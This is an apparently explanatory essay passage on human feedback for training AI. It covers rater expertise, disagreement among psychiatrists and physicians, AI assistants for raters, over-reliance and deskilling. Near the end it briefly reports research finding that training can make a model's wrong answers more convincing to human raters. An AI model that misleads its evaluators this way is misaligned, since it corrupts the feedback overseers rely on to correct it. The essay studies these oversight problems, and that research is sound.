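A professional title also doesn't make someone an expert in every part of their field. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2025 test by Nori and colleagues in which 21 physicians averaged 20% on 304 diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while a system built from several models got 80% to 85.5%. The physicians were generalists, so most of them were probably not experts in the diseases they were asked to diagnose. They also could not consult colleagues or search engines, and the journal publishes unusually difficult cases.

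### Credentials, training and attention

Much feedback work is harder than spotting bad advice about coffee but easier than graduate physics. Two comparisons from 2026 suggest that a credential alone matters little for such work.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 language models, 165 crowd workers and three political science PhD students (themselves) classify texts from 14 political science studies. All the raters used the same written instructions. One task, for example, was to decide whether a text concerned fiscal policy. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

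In the seven studies where the students agreed with one another most, their agreement averaged 0.61. All models except the oldest had between 0.47 and 0.64 agreement with the students. In the other seven studies, agreement among the students averaged 0.28, and the same models had between 0.29 and 0.44 agreement with them. In both sets of studies, the crowd workers agreed with the students less than the models did.

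Knowledge of political science may not explain the difference between the students and the crowd workers. The students were not specialists in all 14 topics, and Nakamura and colleagues expected crowd workers to do worse because they have less incentive to pay attention. The students had also prepared the instructions, so they knew what the wording was supposed to mean. When they rewrote the instructions for one study with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, their agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Some of this gain may have come from reading the same texts a second time, but none of it required more qualified raters.

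The texts that divided the students also tended to divide the models and the crowd workers. This limits how much voting can help, because extra votes are least useful where everybody is unsure. Developers can also use these disagreements to easily find the items worth an expert's time.

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) tests self-declared expertise more directly. In it, 73 people read Reddit comments and decided whether "they" meant a group, a person in general or one specific individual. Crowd workers who had listed "English language" among their skills on Prolific, a recruitment site for research participants, were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who had not.

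Hartmann also recruited seven local students who did well in linguistics classes. They averaged 80.8%, although nearly all spoke English as a second language. With so few students, the difference from the crowd workers was not statistically significant. One student scored 95.7%, the best result overall, slightly above the best model, Kimi K3 (94.5%). Hartmann suspects that Prolific's category didn't make clear that it meant linguistics. The result is therefore more a reason to test raters on the task itself, instead of trusting their self-descriptions, than evidence that knowing linguistics is useless.

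A majority vote of the students and the self-declared experts was right 86.2% of the time, well above either group's average. But many participants made the same mistake with words such as "everyone" and "no one". Hartmann's instructions classed these words as plural, while the participants called them generic, apparently because another part of the instructions pointed that way or because the words take a singular verb. Hartmann decided that the participants had found an inconsistency and revised the categories. A developer who counted these answers as errors and dismissed the people who gave them would have kept the faulty instructions.

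Crowd and expert labels also differ when developers use them to check AI raters. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi et al., 2024) compared 11 models with human judgements from 20 datasets. On graded scores, every model agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that models and non-experts both respond to surface features, while experts apply stricter criteria from their field. These models are now old, but an AI rater that matches a crowd may still not satisfy a specialist.

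### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

Experts may also disagree with one another. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 responses from four language models to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. After training together for 90 minutes, each psychiatrist scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy, likelihood of harm, and "boundaries", meaning how clearly the response acknowledged the limits of an AI system.

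Jafari and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of all variation in the scores that comes from differences between the responses:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{V_{\text{responses}}}{V_{\text{responses}} + V_{\text{raters}} + V_{\text{residual}}}$$

Here $V_{\text{raters}}$ is the variance from some raters being consistently stricter than others. $V_{\text{residual}}$ is the remaining variance, such as when one psychiatrist dislikes a particular response that the other two approved. An ICC of 1 means a score depends only on the response, while an ICC near 0 means the score carries almost no information about the response. By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are excellent. The psychiatrists' values ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening.

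The psychiatrists' scores for boundaries were far apart. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A scored at 4. A low ICC doesn't always mean that raters disagree this much, because when all the responses are about equally good, even small disagreements lower it.

The disagreement was larger on some of the most dangerous subjects. Scores for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts differed from the three psychiatrists' mean by an average of 0.598 points, compared with 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues single out suicide and self-harm as the worst areas, though their figure for hallucinations was slightly higher, at 0.602. The difference between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant but only about a seventh of a point on a five-point scale.

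In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist gave consistent reasons for their scores. Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B asked whether it would lead the person to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat. Expert C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a model has no access to. Expert C also gave high marks for boundaries only if the response stated explicitly that it came from an AI and not a professional, while Expert A was satisfied if it recommended professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

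Psychiatrists could reasonably hold any of these views. But the study had three raters, all trained in the United States, so it can't show how common each view is in the profession. No one rated the same response twice, so it is also unclear how much of the disagreement came from individual raters being inconsistent. Jafari and colleagues present their result as proof that such disagreement can occur, and call for other panels to repeat the study.

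### 60,896 grades from physicians

A much larger set of medical judgements, from OpenAI's health conversation benchmark HealthBench, gives a different first impression. For each decision, a physician read a conversation and a model's response, then judged whether the response met one criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion.

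The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, but not mainly because some graded more strictly than others. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the grades, and the choice of criterion for 15.8%. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Borgohain and Mariathas found no evidence that physicians who graded cases in their own specialty disagreed less than others. However, they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person usually graded, so they could have missed a real effect.

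Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the other 81.8% of the variance as noise in physicians' judgement of individual cases. But it must also include real differences between responses that met a criterion and responses that didn't, because their statistical model has no separate term for the case.

Their most useful result is that physicians disagreed more over conversations with missing information or ambiguous phrasing than over medical questions with no settled answer. Physicians had separately labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation was incomplete or ambiguous, and in 13.4% where the medical question was unsettled, practically the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty. Perhaps physicians easily agree that a response should admit that the evidence is unclear, but find it harder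 to agree about a patient whose age, medication and symptoms each grader has to imagine.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The physicians' and psychiatrists' results conflict less than they first appear to. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, but they decided that the criterion was met 77% of the time, and two people who said "met" at random that often would disagree in only about 35% of cases. Corrected for chance, the physicians' agreement is a little under 0.4, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The psychiatrists' ICC for all eight qualities together was 0.269. The two measures aren't identical, but both results are well below the level that most researchers would call good.

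The studies differ on how much it matters who does the rating, partly because they ask different kinds of questions. Expert C's standard could lower a five-point score for boundaries by two points, whereas a yes-or-no question about one criterion leaves less room for personal standards. A single unusual rater also affects the results much more among three people than among 186. The 2.4% figure captures only a physician's general leniency. Two physicians who approve equally many responses but care about opposite things would add nothing to it, even if they disagreed constantly.

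The finding about medical ambiguity is also compatible with Jafari and colleagues' findings, because it concerns open questions in medicine, while the psychiatrists disagreed about how an AI system should behave. The two studies agree about missing context. Expert B described having to picture the person who would receive each response, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do."

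### Averaging, discussion, context and dissent

Averaging is the usual response to disagreement, and it works when raters' errors are random. If one rater's scores have reliability $r$, the average of $k$ similar raters has reliability

$$r_k = \frac{k r}{1 + (k-1) r}$$

Averaging three psychiatrists' ratings raises their overall reliability from 0.269 to about 0.525. Passing 0.75 would take nine such psychiatrists overall, and 32 for boundaries alone. A developer could in principle pay for that, but a reliable average only means that another panel of the same kind would arrive at roughly the same number. When Expert A gives 4 and Expert C gives 2, a reward model trained on the average of 3 learns a standard that neither expert holds.

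Experts can instead discuss their differences until they agree, a process called adjudication. Jafari and colleagues doubt that this would have helped, because one psychiatrist would have had to give up a defensible view, and a long discussion might produce conformity instead of insight. This objection is good when the dispute is about values, but much weaker when one physician has overlooked a drug interaction, because a colleague can resolve the disagreement by pointing it out.

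A developer might have partly resolved even the dispute about boundaries by ruling that every response must state that it comes from an AI, or that none needs to. Psychiatrists could probably then have agreed on which responses complied. Clearer instructions helped raters agree in Nakamura and colleagues' study. But consistent labels wouldn't show whether such reminders are good for patients.

Supplying missing context looks more promising in general medicine. Borgohain and Mariathas report that the type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but conversations with missing or ambiguous information made up 40% of the cases they examined for this purpose. If filling the gaps lowered disagreement on those conversations from 28.0% to 13.2%, the overall rate in that group of cases would fall from about 19% to 13%, eliminating nearly a third of the disagreements.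 This estimate is optimistic because conversations with gaps may also be harder in other ways.

Filling every gap also has a drawback, because real patients leave things out and a model has to learn when to ask a question and when to give general advice. HealthBench physicians disagreed most on criteria about seeking context, in 30.0% of cases. For these items, it may be better to leave the patient's message as it is and tell the physicians what the developer expects a model to do when it lacks information.

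The remaining option is to preserve the experts' disagreements. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts declare their approach before they start, so that each rating comes with a label such as "safety first". A developer could then see which kind of psychiatrist objected to a response. On subjects where the experts disagree, the developer could make the model more cautious or have a person step in. This takes more raters than developers usually pay for. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the HealthBench cases, so most disagreements are one against one, and nobody can tell a considered minority view from a mistake. The model must also still respond to the user, so somebody has to choose between the views.

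### When expertise is the right qualification

Who should make that choice depends on what the developer wants from raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles: extension, evidence and authority. Raters who serve as an extension apply the developer's preferences to cases the developer has no time to judge. Raters who provide evidence help the developer find out a fact or what a community thinks. Raters with authority settle a question on behalf of the public, and their decision counts because of whom they represent, even if the developer disagrees.

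| Role of the raters | Example from Coyne | Suitable raters | What disagreement suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | People who judge as the developer would | A mistake or an unclear instruction |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | People with relevant expertise | At least one rater is wrong |
| Evidence about opinion | Is it offensive to repeat offensive song lyrics? | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Opinion is divided |
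| Authority | Should the model take a stance on a political controversy? | A random, representative group | The group needs a fair way to decide |

Professional expertise is the natural qualification only when feedback serves as evidence about facts. Coyne points out that InstructGPT was mainly a case of extension, in which labellers apply the developer's own preferences. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences", and they screened labellers for agreement with themselves. A crowd worker who understands the company's wishes can do this job better than a professor who doesn't. When feedback serves as evidence about public opinion, expertise can make it less accurate, because specialists rarely think like the public. A physician is the right person to check a dose, but may misjudge whether a patient will understand the explanation.

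Many real rating tasks mix these roles. Psychiatrists have knowledge relevant to the factual question of whether a reminder that "I am an AI" makes isolated people more or less likely to seek help. But their evidence is limited, since they rated single messages and never saw what happened to anyone afterwards. Whether a company wants such reminders in its product is a matter of extension. The public, including patients and carers, should arguably decide how much risk to vulnerable users is acceptable in return for wider access to support. A psychiatrist who gives one score for boundaries answers all three questions at once, and the developer can't tell which answer produced the score.

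Coyne therefore recommends that developers split up the judgement and collect each part from suitable people, with suitable instructions. They would check doses against expert answers, for example, but would not remove people from a representative panel for being in the minority. This is more expensive than collecting a single score. Developers must also decide how much each part should count when the parts conflict, as when the most accurate response is also the coldest. Coyne concedes this, and notes that developers then face the same choice again, since the weights could reflect their own preferences, evidence about what works or the decision of a representative group.

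## Does an AI assistant improve raters' judgement?

Splitting a judgement among suitable people doesn't make its parts any easier. Checking a drug dose, for example, may still mean a long search through medical guidelines. An AI assistant can do some of this work by giving raters information, such as evidence or a critique, while they make a judgement. This is called rater assistance. Developers like the idea because the assistant should improve along with the models. But raters may simply copy the assistant, and their feedback would then contain its mistakes, which may resemble those of the model they are judging.

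### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following an AI system's advice when it is wrong and one would have judged better alone. Under-reliance means rejecting its advice when it is right. Overall accuracy mixes up the two, so researchers have to compare assisted with unassisted raters separately on the items where the AI is right and on those where it is wrong. If the AI is right on a share $q$ of items, assistance changes raters' accuracy by

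$$\text{gain} = q\,(a_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{right}}) - (1-q)\,(u_{\text{wrong}} - a_{\text{wrong}})$$

Here $a$ is assisted raters' accuracy, $u$ is unassisted raters' accuracy, and the subscripts show whether the AI is right or wrong on the items being rated. The second bracket measures over-reliance, and the gap between $a_{\text{right}}$ and 100% measures under-reliance.

Suppose unassisted raters are right 70% of the time on every kind of item. With assistance, they are right 90% of the time where the AI is right, but only 40% of the time where it is wrong. If the AI is right on 80% of items, assistance raises their overall accuracy by 10 points. If it is right on only half, assistance lowers their accuracy by 5 points. An assistant that helps raters with an easy batch of items can therefore make them less accurate on a difficult one.

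An unassisted group is necessary because people often make the same mistake as the AI without seeing its advice, but researchers don't always include one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these effects, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice. That definition also counts people who would have been wrong without the advice.

Experts over-rely on AI too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A real product would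 probably be wrong less often, but radiologists might then be even less prepared for its mistakes.

### AI critics of code

In one of the first tests of assistance on real feedback work, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to critique code written by ChatGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They used RLHF, so raters had to judge which critiques were best, which is difficult if they can't find the bugs themselves.

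To solve this problem, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and checked that an existing AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then compared critiques of the altered code, and could see which ones had caught the bug because they already knew about at least one real error. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

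CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred the model's critiques to the contractors' in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' weaker results mainly to shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries.

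CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but contained more false alarms. In a further test, contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques. They often deleted comments and rarely added any, so their main contribution was to filter the model's output. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer false alarms, though still more than critiques by unaided contractors.

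OpenAI also ran a critic on ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. Second raters who checked "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. These answers had no gold labels, so some of the difference may come from critiques that persuaded reviewers of problems that weren't real.

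These models are now obsolete, and the programs were short. McAleese and colleagues also didn't test whether a model trained on assisted feedback writes better code. They assumed that catching more bugs would improve the model's code, but warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases, which more data wouldn't remove.

### Sending the doubtful items to people

Google DeepMind's main study of the subject, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), measured over-reliance directly. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, had given to real users. Three people specially trained in fact-checking had judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict served as the gold label.

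The AI fact-checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied about each claim and gave a verdict. Its verdicts were 87.7% accurate. Crowd workers from Prolific, whom DeepMind had not selected for skill at fact-checking, averaged 75.1% without assistance. Their majority votes were right 80.6% of the time, or 84.7% according to the paper's appendix. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would therefore have no reason to keep the crowd workers.

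But the AI was more reliable on some sentences than others, and its confidence indicated where it was weak. To measure confidence, Jain and colleagues ran the AI 50 times per sentence and discarded outputs in the wrong format, which left about 33. They took the most common verdict as the AI's answer and the share of remaining outputs with that verdict as its confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 verdicts were "accurate" and 13 were "inaccurate", the AI's answer was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

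They then accepted the AI's verdict where its confidence was above 0.62 and used the crowd's majority vote for the rest. This sent 280 sentences to people. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time (about 169 sentences) and the crowd 71.3% (about 200). The AI was right on about 1,513 of the other 1,638. Total accuracy was therefore

$$\frac{1{,}513 + 200}{1{,}918} \approx 89.3\%$$

compared with 87.7% when the AI judged everything. People who were worse than the AI overall still added about 30 correct verdicts, because DeepMind used them only where the AI was unsure.

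Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new ones. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.62. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), which builds on this work, explains that such combinations need people and AI to make different mistakes, and some way to exploit the difference. Jain and colleagues used the AI's confidence for this, but some AI raters' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy.

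Routing also limits which errors people can correct. The AI made about 236 mistakes, and about 125 of them were on sentences that no person saw because the AI's confidence was high. Even perfect raters could therefore have raised accuracy only from 89.3% to about 93.5%. The unseen errors are also the most worrying for training, because an AI rater that is confidently wrong about one sentence is likely to be wrong about similar ones. A developer could look for such patterns by having people check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

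### Evidence or verdicts

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They divided crowd workers into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unassisted, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. All of them received warnings that the output could be misleading.

On the 280 low-confidence sentences, the only form of assistance that significantly improved raters' accuracy was showing them the search results and selected quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict.

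| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row. (A caption in the paper gives unassisted accuracy as 69.3%, but the two separate figures for unassisted raters imply 67.3%.) Evidence helped raters where the AI was right and did no detectable harm where it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more where the AI was right, but made raters do much worse than unassisted raters where it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

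Search results without selected quotations made no significant difference, and neither did a pair of AI arguments for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused over-reliance, even though raters could see from the score that the AI was unsure.

The AI's verdict can be wrong even when the quotations it found are sound. A rater who reads that strawberries contain 58.8 mg of vitamin C per 100 g can draw the right conclusion even if the AI didn't. This may be why evidence did no harm on those sentences. It also means the study doesn't show what happens when the evidence itself is misleading, for instance because the search missed the one page that contradicts a claim.

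On easier sentences, the AI would be right more often. If the accuracies in the first two columns stayed the same, raters shown the full output would become more accurate than raters shown only the evidence once the AI was right about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, the AI's own verdicts would be more accurate than either group of raters. Showing raters the verdict would therefore be the best choice only between about 74% and 76%. This is only a rough estimate for individual raters, since the accuracies would change with the sentences. Still, it suggests that if an AI is reliable enough for its verdicts to help raters, a developer may do better to use the verdicts directly.

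Explanations may also do harm by drawing attention away from the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (*Show me the evidence*, 2026) asked 208 crowd workers whether to accept an AI system's verdicts on factual claims or call for more research. Participants could open the documents behind each verdict. They relied on these documents in every version of the experiment, but less often when they also saw a written explanation. In a pilot, where people had unlimited time and only had to say whether a claim was true, they often ignored the AI's verdict and read the documents. Warren and colleagues changed the task to study the AI's influence, but a developer who wants independent judgements might prefer the pilot's design.

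Paying people for accuracy has not reliably prevented over-reliance on AI. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Among unassisted raters, the bonus raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences the AI got wrong, but it didn't reduce over-reliance among raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that was usually wrong on the questions. People were right 27% of the time without AI and 9% with it, and paying for accuracy raised the 9% only to 16%.

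### When raters get better

To measure how much the evidence adds to routing, Jain and colleagues collected more evidence-assisted ratings and again took majority votes. The majority was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences, compared with 71.3% for the unassisted majority in the first experiment. Total accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%, the best result in the study.

The evidence probably doesn't account for all of the improvement. DeepMind had opened the new round to everyone who had taken part before, so these raters had more practice than those in the first experiment. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time on the low-confidence sentences. In a later round, practised raters with no assistance scored 74.1%, one point less. The 91.3% figure also uses the threshold that Jain and colleagues had chosen using the same sentences.

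Assistance helped less in the later round. Unaided raters averaged 82.7% accuracy on the full set, up from 75.1% in the first experiment. Jain and colleagues attribute this to practice on their task and on other teams' factuality tasks, though some weaker raters may also have stopped taking part. Routing still worked, reaching a total accuracy of 90.3% with unassisted majority votes. Showing raters evidence raised this only to 90.5%, and it no longer significantly improved their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences. Showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence score, lowered their accuracy on those sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

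This makes sense if the assistant was mostly doing something the raters could learn to do. A few good quotations help a beginner, who may not know what to search for. Someone who has checked many sentences can find the quotations alone, and deferring to a wrong verdict harms their judgement more. A developer therefore can't test an assistant once and assume the result will last. The gain from practice, 7.6 points on the full set, was also larger than the gain from any form of assistance on the low-confidence sentences.

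Experience with a tool can also lead people to accept its advice more often. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the software's positive flags, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. We can't tell which from these rates, because they don't show how often the radiologists were right to disagree.

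### How suggestions distort an answer key

DeepMind's gold labels came from people who had worked separately from its crowd workers. Many developers instead have a model propose labels and a person approve them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this approach in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers, who labelled the themes in quotations from community conversations. In the main dataset, New Yorkers discussed the pandemic and their decisions about vaccines, and the workers chose from 20 labels.

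Five people read each quotation, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. When they couldn't see GPT-4's suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels it had suggested. When other groups saw the suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them. The suggestions didn't save time, though people felt more confident in their answers. People who were told that the suggestions came from AI still accepted most of them.

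Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4's labels against each set of human labels using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the human labels and adds few others. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Llama 3.1's score rose similarly when it was compared with people who had seen its own suggestions.

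These themes are open to interpretation, so the experiment can't show whether the suggestions made the labels worse. GPT-4 may have identified themes that people overlooked. But the labels changed what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. The number of quotations in which people based vaccine decisions on data rose from four to 19. If people label data with a model's help, a developer who then tests the model against those labels is partly comparing the model with itself.

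Inter-rater agreement wouldn't reveal the problem either. All five people chose the same suggested label 8% of the time without suggestions and 38% of the time when the suggestions were already highlighted on the screen. Agreement went up because everyone had seen the same suggestion.

Developers could give the AI a narrower job. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) proposes that experts decide which pieces of information an answer should contain, while the AI only looks for passages that express them. The AI can still miss a passage, but it doesn't suggest what the standard should be. This works better for judging facts than tone or empathy, which are hard to turn into a list of required information.

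### What 106 experiments found

DeepMind's assisted raters never beat the AI on the full set of sentences, which is a common result. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They reported the differences as Hedges' $g$, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI ($g = -0.23$).

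The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both when people were better ($g = 0.46$), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better ($g = -0.54$). In one set of experiments on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In the same design with pictures of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%.

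Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. If so, assistance helps least on the tasks where developers most want it, those where models outperform their raters. This would also explain why routing was so useful in the DeepMind study, since it selected sentences on which people were still better than the AI.

The meta-analysis found no significant benefit from adding explanations or confidence scores. Results were better for creating content than for choosing among fixed options, which suggests that assistance might help more with writing a critique or a rubric than with picking the better of two answers. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. All the experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so none used current models. Their results also varied so much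 that the averages are a poor guide to any particular tool.

Newer studies have mixed results. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalyses a study in which clinicians diagnosed melanoma, a skin cancer. The clinicians did better with AI support than alone, but on average they still scored slightly below the AI. The same paper cites a coding benchmark on which an AI agent alone passed 0.67% of tasks, people alone passed 18.89%, and the two together passed 31.11%. This result fits the earlier pattern, because people were far better than the agent.

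*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) is an exception. It tested an assistant for reviewing requests for default judgments, which courts can issue against someone who fails to respond to a lawsuit. Unassisted people were less accurate than the assistant on every legal requirement they checked, but with its help they were more accurate than the assistant on most requirements. They followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most. One possible reason is that they checked specific requirements one at a time, which may make a mistake easier to notice than in a single overall verdict.

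### Deciding before seeing the advice

If raters tend to follow the AI's answer, a developer could make them decide before they see it. This is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a measure that interrupts automatic acceptance. In experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, such measures worked better than explanations when the AI was wrong. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that participants disliked the measures and that the people who benefited most were already inclined to reason things through.

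Later results have been mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of AI-assisted diagnosis, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did better than clinicians with conventional resources by 9.9 percentage points, and those who saw it second did better by 6.8 points. The difference between the two AI-assisted groups was not statistically significant.

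*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what can go wrong. In the experiment, 86 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The AI was right on 92.5% of pairs. In one condition, its answer appeared alongside the photographs. In another, people decided first, saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs, and could then change their decision. The following accuracies come from the shares of correct and incorrect decisions that the paper reports.

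| Condition | AI right | AI wrong | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision, before any advice | 89.4% | 74.4% | 88.3% |
| Advice shown from the start | 94.0% | 71.7% | 92.3% |
| Advice shown only after a disagreement | 95.7% | 62.4% | 93.2% |

When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in about 59% of cases where it was right and 16% where it was wrong. They still did not do significantly better overall than people who saw the advice from the start, and they did worse on the pairs the AI got wrong.

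Much of the problem was that people and the AI made the same mistakes. On about a quarter of the pairs that the AI got wrong, the person's first answer was also wrong, so the AI's advice matched it and they had no reason to reconsider. When Kokje and colleagues excluded these cases, people who decided first did better than those who saw the advice immediately. Each person saw only three pairs per condition on which the AI was wrong, so the accuracies for those pairs are imprecise.

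A developer who rechecks only the items on which raters and the AI assistant disagree will miss the errors they share. These errors may become more common if, as Wen and colleagues found, training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. An assistant built from a similar model might also rate those answers as correct.

Raters' first judgements can also influence the AI if it sees them. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 21 versions of language models 61 difficult medical cases, with or without a simulated clinician's opinion. When the clinician's list of possible diagnoses left out the correct one, the models' own lists were less likely to include it, by 5.4 percentage points on average and 29.8 points for GPT-4o. This happened even though the models were told to do their own analysis. Versions that did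 more reasoning before answering were often less affected, and telling the model that the clinician was uncertain also reduced the effect.

The AI's opinion is a useful second opinion only if the AI hasn't seen the rater's answer. A developer can have the rater and the AI judge each item separately and save both answers before either sees the other's. This adds a step per item, but the raters' saved answers show how accurate they are without help. On items with gold labels, the developer can compare these first answers with the final ones to measure over-reliance during ordinary work, without hiring a separate unassisted group.

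## Do people lose skill when they work with AI?

A developer who saves raters' first answers can also see whether those answers change over months of work with an assistant. A decline might mean deskilling, the loss of a person's unaided ability after working with AI. But raters might still know how to check an answer and do it less carefully because they expect the assistant to catch what they miss. New raters who have had an assistant from the start may never have learned to check answers in the first place.

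People who are making less effort may improve as soon as the AI assistant is gone or their pay depends on accuracy, while people who have lost a skill need practice and people who never had it need teaching. Researchers can show that people lost a skill only if they measured it before those people started using AI, and they need a comparison group that learns without AI to show that it kept people from learning. Low effort is the hardest cause to identify, because someone who gives up on a problem may not care about it or may not know how to solve it.

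### Experienced doctors in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The software switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

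The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. In the three months before the software arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it (22.4%). Given the margin of error, this six-point fall could be as small as 1.6 points or as large as 10.5.

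These doctors clearly had the skill already, so the study measures a loss of either skill or effort. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they decide without it. But they had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, an obvious sign of effort.

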